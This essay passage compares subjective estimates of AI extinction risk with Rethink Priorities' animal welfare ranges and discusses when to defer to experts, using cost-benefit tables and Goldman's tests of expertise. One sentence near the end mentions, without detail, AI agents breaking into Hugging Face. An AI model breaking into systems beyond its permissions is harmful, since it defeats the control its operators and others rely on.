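Some philosophers think that evidence like this supports only a range. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, describes a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Joyce, Levi, Sturgeon and Walley argue that a reasonable person's credence here could be a range, such as 10% to 80%. Having little evidence doesn't always lead to a range. Almost nobody knows whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly the right answer, whereas the evidence from the bag doesn't support any particular number.

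Suppose the evidence about AI supports only a range from 0.1% to 30%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. If a measure costs $C$ and removes a share $r$ of the risk, and extinction would be a loss of $L$, the measure is worth its cost when

$$p>\frac{C}{rL}.$$

Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each makes $L$ $8,000 trillion. The costs and effects in the table are invented.

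| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if p(doom) is above | Answer for 0.1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.0125% | yes |
| Ten-year halt to advanced AI | $80 trillion | 10% | 10% | depends on the number |
| Worldwide ban on advanced chips | $1,600 trillion | 40% | 50% | no |

People whose estimates range from 0.1% to 30% should still agree to fund the research and reject the ban, but they can't agree about the halt until they know whether the risk is above or below 10%. A reader of Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, commented that 2% and 17% chances of extinction justify very similar policies. That is true of the research, but the halt would be well worth doing at 17% and not at 2%.

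The ends of the range are judgements too. If the lower end were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the research would no longer be clearly worthwhile, and a range from 0% to 100% would not help anyone decide. The share of risk that each measure removes is probably at least as uncertain as the risk itself. People who forecast a low risk may also already be assuming that governments will step in. Another of Hanania's readers warned that it would then make no sense to cite their forecasts as a reason for governments to do nothing.

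Elga rejects ranges because they can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose somebody offers two bets on the stranger's bag. The first loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't. The second wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. Someone who puts the chance of toothpaste at 10% to 80% could refuse the first bet because the chance might be as high as 80%, then refuse the second because it might be as low as 10%. Taking both would have earned her $5 whatever came out of the bag.

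She can avoid this by considering the bets together, but governments often make decisions years apart and in different departments. One official could cite 0.1% when rejecting a safety rule, and another could cite 30% when refusing to license a useful product. Each decision might be defensible by itself, but together they could leave the country worse off than if both officials had used the same number, even a poor one. A range is therefore safest when the same people use it for all related decisions.

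Planners have other methods that don't need a precise probability. David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, said on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*) that people whom governments pay to look 50 or 100 years ahead often prefer scenario planning or methods such as info-gap decision theory. In an info-gap analysis, planners start with a best guess and work out how wrong it could be before a plan stops being acceptable. With a best guess of 3% for p(doom), the research in the table would still be worth it if the true figure were 200 times lower, but the halt would be worth it only if the true figure were more than three times higher.

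Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is stricter, because they want policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. At a p(doom) of one in a million, the research would be worth only $80 million, far less than it costs. Preparing for pandemics passes this test easily. Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, cites a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries, to guard against a disease that might kill 50 to 80 million people. The same preparation would also help if AI made engineered diseases more likely. But a government that uses only this test will never pay for anything that only reduces the risk from AI, however high that risk turns out to be.

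### The claim that even 1% is enough

Since the research is worthwhile at such low probabilities, its supporters may be tempted to say, without further argument, that the risk is surely at least 1%. The temptation is greater for anyone who counts future generations, because if extinction would prevent the lives of $10^{30}$ people, even a tiny reduction in the risk seems to outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a very small chance of an infinite reward is worth pursuing.

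Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". When critics call an ambitious claim about the future implausible and poorly supported, its defenders reply that even a 1% chance that it is true would matter enormously, but they give no new reason to think the chance is that high. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk of extinction is very high now but will soon drop by several factors of ten and stay low for perhaps a million years. Without such a drop, preventing extinction this century would save far fewer future lives, because something else would probably kill everyone later.

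He objects that people can invent dramatic possibilities without limit. In his example, everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, a terrible outcome to which he would give a probability below $10^{-100}$. Most detailed stories about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict one another. The gambit also becomes weaker each time someone uses it, since an argument that relies on three independent claims, each with a 1% chance, has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

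The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, says he was warning against dismissing a possibility with enormous stakes just because it is probably false, not trying to prove that the chance is 1%. A house will probably never burn down, but its owner should still insure it. To ignore the time of perils, a person would have to show that its probability is negligible, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Chappell also denies that the sceptic's starting point is automatically the right one. Both sides begin with assumptions about what is plausible, and each must give reasons to persuade the other.

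This is a good answer, and the carols comparison is unfair in one respect. Nobody wants a future of compulsory carols, whereas most people want to avoid disasters and may keep trying to. But Chappell's point doesn't supply a probability, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can accept his argument about insurance and still not buy any.

With p(doom), the criticism is fair against people who say "even if it's only 1%" and stop there. It is less fair against Carlsmith, who gave reasons for each of his premises. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith showed that he finds those reasons weak, but that is a disagreement about the quality of the arguments.

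He has another reason for suspicion, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers once worried about many possible causes of extinction. They looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change and found that the risks were small. Their concern then moved to AI and engineered diseases, where there is much less evidence to check. Suppose someone thinks that ten independent causes each have a 2% chance of ending humanity this century, for a total of about 18%. If scientists show that eight of them are practically harmless, her total should fall to about 4%. To keep it at 18%, she would have to raise the other two to almost 10% each, and she has learned nothing that would justify this.

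Thorstad would go further and lower the estimate for AI as well, because similar warnings have failed before. That is reasonable for someone whose main evidence is that worried people keep making predictions, but less so for someone who worries because of how AI systems behave, since the rarity of large asteroids has no bearing on that. Thorstad is reluctant to give a number, but Pierson and Gibert recall that when he had to, he put existential risk at roughly a hundredth of the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six, or around 0.2% from all causes before 2100. If AI accounted for even a tenth of that, the research in the table would still be worth its cost.

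## A comparison with estimates of animal welfare ranges

People who compare the suffering of different animals, like people who forecast extinction, need a number for something nobody can measure directly. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders and charities, tried to base its numbers on published studies of animals. Its Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and covered pigs, chickens, carp, salmon, octopuses, shrimp, crayfish, crabs, bees, black soldier flies and silkworms.

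The project estimated each animal's welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst welfare the animal can have at any one time, relative to a human's. If an animal has a range of 0.5, its best experiences are half as good as a human's best, and its worst are half as bad as a human's worst. The median estimate for chickens was 0.332.

Donors want such figures because they may have to choose between funding malaria nets and funding campaigns against battery cages. *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted* (Fischer, 2024) considers this problem for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar they give. It uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a unit from health economics. Averting one DALY is as good as giving a person an extra year in full health.

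### What the project assumes

The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. If hedonism is true, the ability to write a novel raises a person's welfare range only if it makes her best feelings better or her worst ones worse. The project also assumes unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whichever animal has them.

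Rethink Priorities illustrates how to use a welfare range with an invented example. In it, hens in conventional cages are halfway from neutral to the worst they can feel, and hens in a cage-free system are a quarter of the way there. Moving a hen out of a cage therefore improves her welfare by a quarter of the distance between neutral and the worst she can feel. If the best and worst feelings of both hens and people are equally far from neutral, and a hen's range is 0.332, this is worth 0.083 DALYs a year. Moving twelve hens would then do about as much good each year as giving one person another healthy year.

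A welfare range compares feelings at a single moment, so the estimates don't imply that three chickens are worth one person. Humans also live much longer than chickens. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for ten years has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a person who lives for eighty. The figures are still easy to misread. The post *Weighing Animal Worth* inverts the medians and lists 3 for chickens and 32 for shrimp, against 1 for humans. Fischer has seen people calculate that 100 humans equal about 33 chickens, which gets the comparison backwards.

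### From traits to a number for the chicken

There is no agreed measure of how intense an animal's feelings are, so the researchers began with theories about what feelings are for. Depending on the theory, pleasure and pain signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare very different options, or help it learn. Under any of these theories, an animal that thinks, chooses and feels in more complex ways might have more intense experiences. The team therefore looked for "proxies", its term for traits that indicate this complexity. Examples are parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop a response that used to earn a reward and switch to another.

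Specialists then searched the literature for evidence of more than 90 proxies in the 11 species, and marked each proxy "likely yes", "lean yes", "lean no", "likely no" or "unknown". *The Welfare Range Table*, which presents the results, warns that many proxies are unknown and that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait. Other reviewers checked 15% of the traits for each animal. They changed a handful of unknowns to "lean yes", but never changed a positive verdict to a negative one or the reverse. This suggests that the verdicts don't depend much on who reads the studies.

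Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the project turned the verdicts into scores. "Likely yes" means a probability between 75% and 100% that the animal has the trait, "lean yes" 50–75%, "lean no" 25–50% and "likely no" 0–25%. "Unknown" counts as zero. For each trait, a program picks a probability from the right band and uses it to decide at random whether the chicken has the trait. It repeats the whole process 10,000 times. Traits that the team was highly confident about count five times as much as the others, and the project assumes that humans have every trait.

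The table shows how this would work with only five traits and invented verdicts. The last column is the average over many simulations.

| Trait | Weight | Verdict for the chicken | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | likely yes | 4.375 |
| B | 5 | unknown | 0 |
| C | 1 | likely yes | 0.875 |
| D | 1 | lean yes | 0.625 |
| E | 1 | likely no | 0.125 |
| Total | 13 | | 6 |

The chicken gets 6 points out of a possible 13, or 0.46.

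Some models use this score unchanged, while another cubes it, which would reduce 0.46 to about 0.10. A model called "undiluted experience" divides an animal's score on traits related to feeling by its score on traits related to thinking, so a simple animal with strong feelings can score higher than a human. The team left out several other models it had built, including the Equality Model, which could have looked deliberately biased in favour of animals, and another for which too much of the necessary data was missing.

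The team then adjusted for how fast animals experience time. Some animals can see a light flickering when it looks steady to a person, and they may have more moments of experience per second. Rethink Priorities gave a 70% chance that such differences in speed exist and matter morally, and a 40% chance that flicker vision roughly tracks them. Multiplying these gives the 28% weight that Duffy uses. This weight would raise the welfare range by about 14% for an animal that could see flicker at 1.5 times the human rate.

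The team next adjusted for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It started from estimates published in 2019 by the researchers Marcus Davis, Daniela Waldhorn and Peter Wildeford. Combining these gave a median probability of 82% that chickens are sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. The team then counted how many relevant behaviours chickens show and compared the total with the number that people can perform unconsciously. If an animal does only what people can do without awareness, its behaviour is little evidence of awareness. Chickens do more than that, so their median rose to 90%. To keep this evidence from moving the estimate too far, the team raised the ratio of the two totals to the power of a quarter. Duffy calls this exponent "somewhat arbitrary" and says a half or a sixth would be equally justified.

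For each model, the team multiplied each simulated welfare range by a probability of sentience to get a distribution of results. It combined eight of these distributions with equal weight, then added a ninth model that uses only the ratio of neurons in the animal's body to neurons in a human's, which is 0.0024 for a chicken. The combined median for chickens is 0.327 in Duffy's version of the results and 0.332 in the main table, which Rethink Priorities published separately.

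### The results and the 2024 revision

The table gives Rethink Priorities' medians and 90% intervals for three of the animals. The means are from Duffy's slightly different version, and the last column gives means from the project's later book, as quoted by a reader.

| Animal | Median | 90% interval | Mean | Mean in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
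| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

These figures already account for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. Dividing them by the probability of sentience gives very rough estimates of the welfare range if the animal is sentient: 0.37 for a chicken and 0.10 for a shrimp. The shrimp's low median therefore reflects doubt about whether it feels anything, as well as about how much it feels.

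The mean estimate for shrimp is about six times the median, because in a few simulations shrimp have a wider welfare range than humans. Donors who want to do the most good on average would normally use the mean, as with a person's probability of doom. Fischer has said the team preferred medians because extreme values have too much influence on means. He also warned against using the numbers for any decision that depends on their third significant figure.

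In *Weighing animal welfare*, Fischer and his co-authors (2024) presented revised estimates. The mean for shrimp rose by about 40%, from 0.19 to 0.27. People have also quoted 0.08 as the book's figure for shrimp, which may be its median. If so, the median rose by a factor of about 2.6, from 0.031. One reader calculated an almost ninefold increase by comparing the earlier median, 0.031, with the revised mean, 0.27.

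Fischer said in *New Open Access Book*, which announced the publication, that the basic method was the same. He has since told readers that the team stands behind only the book's figures, but Rethink Priorities' website still showed the original table in August 2026. *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, also uses the original figures of 52% for pigs and 33% for chickens. No newer set of estimates seems to have replaced the book's in 2025 or 2026.

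### What is measured and what is judged

People who read the same experimental studies should mostly agree on whether chickens can learn to reverse a habit. But experiments can't show how much reversal learning has to do with pain, so the researchers had to judge which traits matter, which ones deserve five times the weight, whether to cube the score, and how much to trust each model.

The example with five traits shows how much these judgements can matter. If a new study changed trait D from "lean yes" to "likely yes", the chicken's score would rise from 0.46 to 0.48, whereas cubing the original score would lower it to about 0.10. A study showing that the chicken probably has trait B would raise the score to 0.80, but the effect would be that large only because somebody decided that trait B should count five times as much as trait D.

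The neuron model has a similar effect on the actual results for chickens. Without it, the 90% interval runs from 0.086 to 0.892, so the top is about ten times the bottom. Adding the model with a weight of one-ninth lowers the bottom to 0.002, and the top is then more than 400 times the bottom. Because one-ninth is more than 5%, the neuron figure fills the lowest twentieth of the combined distribution. The median falls only from 0.368 to 0.327. But if neuron counts had more than half the weight, the median would also fall to about 0.002, without any new facts about chickens.

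One critic, who uses the estimates in calculations about charities, finds it hard to imagine any evidence that could show how to weight the nine models. The critic thinks it would be quite reasonable to put a shrimp's welfare range at one in a million, which is roughly the ratio of its neurons to a human's and 80,000 times lower than 0.08. If reasonable people can disagree by that much after reading the same studies, the estimates depend far more on judgement than on the studies.

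In reply, Rethink Priorities doubts that neuron counts are a good guide to how intense feelings are, and points out that some ways of using them would raise the estimates for invertebrates. It includes many proxies because each is relevant on at least one theory of feelings and there is no independent way to check which ones work. It also argues that evidence about what animals can do is the only objective guide available, so the team shouldn't assume differences between animals and people that it can't support.

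That last reply doesn't fully answer the critic. The evidence shows what animals can do but doesn't determine the formula for inferring feelings from abilities, and assuming that feelings are similar until someone finds a difference is also a judgement. Some of the team's choices do lower the estimates. For example, it counts every unknown trait as absent, although the history of research suggests that animals have many undiscovered abilities. But people have also studied few of the traits that animals probably lack. Rethink Priorities accepts that it might be reasonable to lower its results by 25–50% for this reason, but rejects a 90% cut.

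The estimates for fish also depend heavily on the probability that fish are sentient. Davis, Waldhorn and Wildeford had not estimated this for carp and salmon, so the project used their figures for crabs, which gave carp a median probability of 33%. If the project had used the chicken's 90% instead, the carp's welfare range would have been closer to 0.25 than to 0.09. Rethink Priorities writes that there is no good argument for giving carp less than a 30% chance of being sentient, yet the low end of its own 90% interval is 8%.

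The published intervals cover only some of this uncertainty because, as Duffy explains, they assume the method is sound. When Rethink Priorities considers the whole question, it relies on personal credences, as people do when they state a p(doom). Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it gives a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another. The team has not published a calculation behind this number.

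Other estimates have even wider ranges. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated animal consciousness for Open Philanthropy, guessed in 2018 that a year of a chicken's life was worth between 0.00005 and 10 years of a human's. The top of that range is 200,000 times the bottom, even though he gave it only an 80% chance of being right. His estimate isn't directly comparable with welfare ranges because it concerns the value of a year of life. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2022), an article in the philosophy of science, concludes that every available method of comparing welfare is imperfect, and recommends choosing one openly for each task.

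### Side by side with p(doom)

Welfare ranges and p(doom) both rely on judgement, but readers can learn much more about how Rethink Priorities reached its figures.

| | A typical p(doom) | A welfare range |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | a future event that people may prevent | a capacity that an animal has now |
| Published inputs | usually none, though Carlsmith published the probabilities he multiplied | verdicts on more than 90 traits, and neuron counts |
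| Reproducible calculation | rarely | yes, with public code |
| Stated interval | rarely, and often very wide, such as 10–90% | 0.002 to 0.869 for a chicken, if the method is sound |
| Evidence that would change it | seldom stated, except in studies that ask for cruxes | findings about which traits animals have, and how much each one matters |
| Whether anyone can check it | not directly, though some forecasts of smaller events can be checked | no |

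The website for the book *Weighing Animal Welfare* links to the proxies, the neuron data and the code, so someone who thinks the weights are wrong can change them and rerun the calculation. Readers can also find mistakes. In one example, Rethink Priorities supposes that human welfare runs from 0 to 100 and chicken welfare from −9 to 1, and says that moving a hen out of a cage would avert 0.225 DALYs a year. The hen's gain is a quarter of the negative range, or 2.25, and dividing that by 100 gives 0.0225, so the published figure is ten times too high. Nobody could check for a similar mistake in how Hinton combined his colleagues' opinions.

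Publishing the method also makes it harder to adjust a result that looks wrong. The project's median welfare range is 0.071 for bees and 0.056 for salmon. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have the wider range, but it kept the result because it knew no non-arbitrary way to change it. Carlsmith, by contrast, allowed for his doubts about the whole argument while choosing his premise probabilities, so his readers can't separate those doubts from his view of each premise.

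Rethink Priorities takes other people's opinions into account, as Hinton did when he lowered his estimate to 10–20%. It describes the weight it gives to neuron counts as partly a compromise with what others in its community believe. But readers can measure the effect of this compromise, because without the neuron model the median welfare range for chickens would have been 0.368.

Anyone who runs the code will get the same welfare ranges, but they will be wrong if feelings have little to do with the traits on the list. Someone could also write a program that calculates p(doom) from a hundred facts about AI systems, but the result would deserve little trust without good reasons to connect those facts with extinction. For welfare ranges the connection is at least plausible, since most people would expect an animal's behaviour and nervous system to be related to how it feels.

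A welfare range describes animals that exist now, while p(doom) is a forecast. Publishing a p(doom) may alarm governments into reducing the risk, but publishing a welfare range can't change how much a chicken is able to suffer. Biologists also have living chickens to study, and no superintelligence exists yet.

Welfare ranges are harder to test than estimates of the probability of doom. AI forecasters also make predictions about benchmarks and about accidents that might precede a disaster, and those predictions can turn out wrong. No prediction about a future event follows from a welfare range, so no event could show it was wrong. Even if scientists learned everything about a chicken's behaviour and brain, they would still need a theory that connects those facts with how strongly the chicken feels.

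### Whether people defer to one and discount the other

People may trust welfare ranges less than p(doom) estimates, even though welfare ranges have more published support than almost any p(doom). Newspapers repeat Hinton's 10–20% without explaining how he reached it, while many people find a chicken's welfare range of 0.332 hard to believe as soon as they see it. But no survey or experiment seems to have compared how far people shift their own estimates towards each kind of number.

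Some people do the opposite. The critic who would allow one in a million for shrimp also uses 0.332 for chickens in their own calculations. The same critic puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million, which is at least a million times lower than Hubinger's figure. The critic starts from how long mammal species usually last and adds that people have a lot of control over how AI develops.

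The same critic thinks that several animal charities and funders rely too much on welfare ranges, treating them as accurate to within a factor of ten. Another reader used the chicken estimate to ask whether saving human lives does more harm than good, since the people saved will eat meat. The reader calculated that each extra week of healthy human life comes with around six days of chicken suffering, equivalent to a little over two days of human suffering, and decided that saving lives was still worthwhile.

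Some economists also want to use such estimates in public policy. Budolfson, Espinosa, Fischer and colleagues argue that governments often ignore animal welfare partly because they have had no common scale for measuring how a policy affects people and animals.

Other donors want lower numbers. In 2026 Rethink Priorities offered the Donor Compass, a quiz-based tool to help people decide where to give. When someone asked for more options that give animals little weight, the organisation's chief executive, Marcus A. Davis, agreed that these could be valuable but said the quiz had to be simple. He suggested that people with detailed views use the advanced version.

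These cases show that some people defer to welfare ranges and others don't, but not which is more common. A researcher could find out by asking people for their own estimates, showing them a published one and asking again. On a logarithmic scale, someone who raises their p(doom) from 1% to about 3% after seeing an estimate of 10% has moved halfway towards it, as has someone who raises their estimate of a chicken's welfare range from 0.003 to 0.03 after seeing 0.3. If people moved much further towards published p(doom) estimates than towards published welfare ranges, the suspicion would be right. Researchers could then test three possible reasons for the difference.

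#### Moral assumptions

A person can believe Hubinger's number without accepting any particular theory of what makes life good, but a welfare range assumes hedonism. Someone who thinks friendship or knowledge matters in itself can reasonably give chickens a lower figure. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories, so rejecting hedonism probably changes the gap between people and animals by less than a factor of ten. Elsewhere the organisation suggests rejecting hedonism would lower the animal estimates by about two-thirds.

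Applying that reduction to the chicken gives 0.11. Halving it again, to allow for traits that chickens probably lack but nobody has studied, gives about 0.055. Even then, in the invented example above, it would take only about 73 hens leaving their cages to equal a healthy year for one person. Rejecting hedonism can therefore justify a large discount, but it doesn't justify ignoring chickens.

Rejecting unitarianism can have a much larger effect, because someone who thinks human welfare matters more could discount animal welfare by any amount. Rethink Priorities calls such views very hard to defend and cites reviews that find deep problems in the most systematic attempt to defend them. Someone who holds such a view can still accept the estimate that a chicken's worst pain is a third as bad as a human's, but disagree about what people owe to chickens.

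#### Unwelcome conclusions

A wide welfare range for chickens suggests that many people do something very bad several times a week when they eat chicken. A high p(doom) is frightening, but most people who believe it can carry on much as before. People might therefore have a stronger motive to reject the chicken estimate. But the same motive can affect people's judgment on both subjects, as it did with Gowers.

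The wish to justify eating meat also can't explain all the disbelief. People object to the estimate that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, although lowering the estimate for bees would not make it easier to justify eating anything. They may find it hard to imagine that an insect feels much. If diet were the main reason, meat-eaters would reject the estimates for pigs and chickens more often than vegetarians do, but the two groups would react similarly to the estimate for bees.

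The book includes a chapter on whether people's intuitions about such comparisons are reliable. Rethink Priorities argues that if the practical implications of a welfare range seem absurd, the fault may be in one of the many other assumptions needed to reach them. This is fair, but it means a surprising result is only weak evidence against the method. The team has no experiment to check its answers against, so if it also sets intuitions aside, very little could show that the method has gone wrong.

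#### The authors' standing

Hinton has a Nobel Prize and helped to invent the technology he warns about, while few people outside animal advocacy and effective altruism have heard of the Moral Weight Project. Some people who know of the project suspect bias. In a 2026 comment on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund*, a reader complained that half of the fund's research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, that two had been deeply involved in the Moral Weight Project, and that nobody on the team seemed to specialise in global health. The reader had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests, so the details may not be reliable.

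The concern is reasonable, because people who already care about chickens could unintentionally favour models that give chickens high scores. But most alignment researchers also took up their work because they were already worried, so anyone who discounts welfare ranges for this reason should also discount alignment researchers' p(doom)s. The best remedy in both cases would be to have people with different views choose the weights or premises themselves. Open Philanthropy did something like this with Carlsmith's premises. Sceptics of the Moral Weight Project could start from its public code and agree on weights before seeing the results. The difference between their figure for chickens and the project's 0.332 would show how much the choice of researchers matters.

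## Why people defer to these numbers, and when they should

Nobody seems to have measured how much people change their own p(doom) when they hear someone else's. The nearest evidence is about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In October 2022, Sam Clarke surveyed users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about whom they deferred to on timelines. The 91 respondents could give a first, second and third choice.

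Respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, whose model Carlsmith cited for his timelines premise. Both answers were at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next. Respondents named the AI Impacts surveys, which had thousands of participants, less often than any of these.

The survey may understate deference, because people in this field like to say they have thought a question through, and because someone can absorb a forecast without noticing. One reader of the results admitted that even the view they regarded as their own was heavily influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. But the respondents were 91 volunteers from two forums, so their answers don't represent anyone else's, and a person who copies Cotra's dates may still work out their own p(doom).

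The evidence that people defer to estimates of p(doom) itself comes mostly from what individuals say. One forecaster has published a ranking of whose estimates deserve weight, putting careful individuals such as Cotra and Carlsmith at the top, panels of forecasters next and surveys of AI researchers near the bottom. Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, asked in *The Extinction Tournament* whether people should lower their estimates in response to the much lower ones from a forecasting tournament. But the tournament's participants barely changed their estimates after months of reading one another's, so people who already have a view may not defer much.

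Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, infers that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people separately from his arguments. His evidence is the response to "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death as virtually certain. Garfinkel notes that the essay caused a big reaction although it contained no substantial new arguments, and he can't imagine it having nearly as much effect under another author's name. His inference seems right, though some people reacted by disagreeing, as Garfinkel did.

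Politicians quote the numbers too. On 9 September 2026, the day after Hubinger's post, Senator Ted Cruz said on television that he had once asked Elon Musk for the odds of AI destroying humanity. Musk answered 10–20%, and Cruz reacted with "holy crap", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Senator Bernie Sanders emphasized who was giving the warning, saying in Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, says in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before.

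It is harder to show that a number changed any of their minds. The week before, Sanders and a colleague in the House had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had said in July that he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks". President Trump heard the same warnings and said he had no concerns about extinction. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face had also given Congress a reason to worry that didn't depend on anyone's p(doom).

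There is good evidence that people quote these estimates widely, and some evidence that people close to AI safety defer to a few individuals. There is hardly any evidence that politicians or the public have adopted researchers' probabilities as their own.

### Five tests for choosing an expert

Deferring can be sensible. Garfinkel says that if he had ten hours to form a view about some use of nanotechnology, he wouldn't spend them learning chemistry, and he wouldn't ignore people who had already studied the question. It is harder to know whom to follow when those people disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use without being able to judge the subject herself. The table applies them to the three groups whose numbers people quote most.

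| Evidence | Alignment researchers | Machine-learning researchers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments they offer | long and detailed | surveys record almost none | short written reasons |
| Agreement with other experts | most think the risk is substantial, but many learned the case from the same few people | very little | most give low estimates, but they often discuss forecasts together |
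| Credentials | jobs and publications within a small field | degrees, posts and prizes for work on AI | a title earned from scored forecasts |
| Interests and biases | their work matters more if the risk is high, though some own shares in AI companies | their careers depend on AI going ahead | a reputation for sober forecasts |
| Track record | short and mixed | inconsistent forecasts of dates | excellent on short questions, poor on AI progress |

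No group does well on every test, and the alignment researchers' greatest strength is their arguments. A layperson usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks she can still learn something by watching a debate. If one side keeps answering the other's points and its own points go unanswered, that side probably knows more. In the 2023 project, for example, the sceptics' summaries left out the other side's argument that survival also requires many things to go right. This counts in the concerned group's favour, but only slightly, because people who spend their careers on a subject will have more answers ready, and Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. Some philosophers doubt that the test works at all, since a layperson may need expertise to tell a real rebuttal from something that only sounds like one.

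Credentials reflect the opinions of established experts, who award them to newcomers who have learned what the field considers important. Hinton's Nobel Prize is good evidence that he understands neural networks, but much weaker evidence that he can predict what a superintelligence would do or how governments would respond. No institution certifies anyone to make such predictions.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. Suppose an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Laypeople can't tell today whether she is right, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. If her predictions keep coming true, a layperson who doesn't understand her method can still conclude that it works. Forecasters can't build up a record like this for predictions of human extinction.

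This matters for a comparison that campaigners like. Joep Meindertsma, who leads the campaign group PauseAI, asks in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* whether you would board a test flight if aircraft engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. You shouldn't, but that is partly because a great many flights have shown that aircraft engineers know what they are talking about. AI researchers have no such record on catastrophes. (His 14% appears to be the mean answer to a survey question in 2022. The median was 5%.)

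Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the strong sense has many true beliefs about the main questions in a subject and can use them to answer new questions. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence, the arguments and what leading people in the subject think of them, but her own conclusions may be wrong. Alignment researchers are clearly experts on AI doom in the weak sense, but nobody can yet show that anyone is an expert on it in the strong sense.

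### Why a hundred experts can count as two

When almost all the experts agree, a layperson can usually follow them. Hanania points out that this doesn't help with p(doom), because the experts disagree. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the 25th percentile estimate was 1% and the 75th percentile estimate was 25%.

She might go by the bigger group instead, but Goldman shows why this can fail. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once she has heard the guru, hearing a thousand followers tells her nothing more. In general, if expert $X$ believes a claim $H$ and expert $Y$ then agrees, the second opinion multiplies her odds on $H$ by

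$$\frac{P(Y\text{ agrees}\mid X\text{ believes }H,\ H\text{ is true})}{P(Y\text{ agrees}\mid X\text{ believes }H,\ H\text{ is false})}.$$

If $Y$ is as likely to go along with $X$ when $X$ is wrong as when $X$ is right, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and a researcher warns her that they will. The researcher would give this warning 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so it triples her odds and raises her estimate to 25%. Then a second researcher gives her the same warning.

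- If he is a loyal student who would agree 90% of the time either way, her credence stays at 25%.
- If he has checked the argument, and would have agreed 90% of the time if the claim were true but only 60% if it were false, her credence rises to 33%.
- If he is as reliable as the first researcher and worked entirely alone, it rises to 50%.

An alignment researcher who learned the subject from Yudkowsky's essays can still add evidence, provided she read them critically enough that she might have rejected them, but an outsider can rarely tell whether she read them that way.

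Averages across people have the same problem as averages across Kauk's language models. The table uses the same formula, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, to give the effective number of independent experts in a group.

| Experts | $r=0$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A hundred experts with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ give about as much information as two independent ones. Adding another nine hundred makes almost no difference, because the effective number of independent experts can never exceed $1/r$. Adding people who got their views elsewhere helps much more. Fifty researchers from one tradition and fifty from another, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between them, are equivalent to about four independent experts. This is a good reason to read superforecasters and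 alignment researchers together, even for someone who trusts one group more. The actual correlations are unknown, so we can't use the table to work out how many independent experts the AI safety field amounts to.

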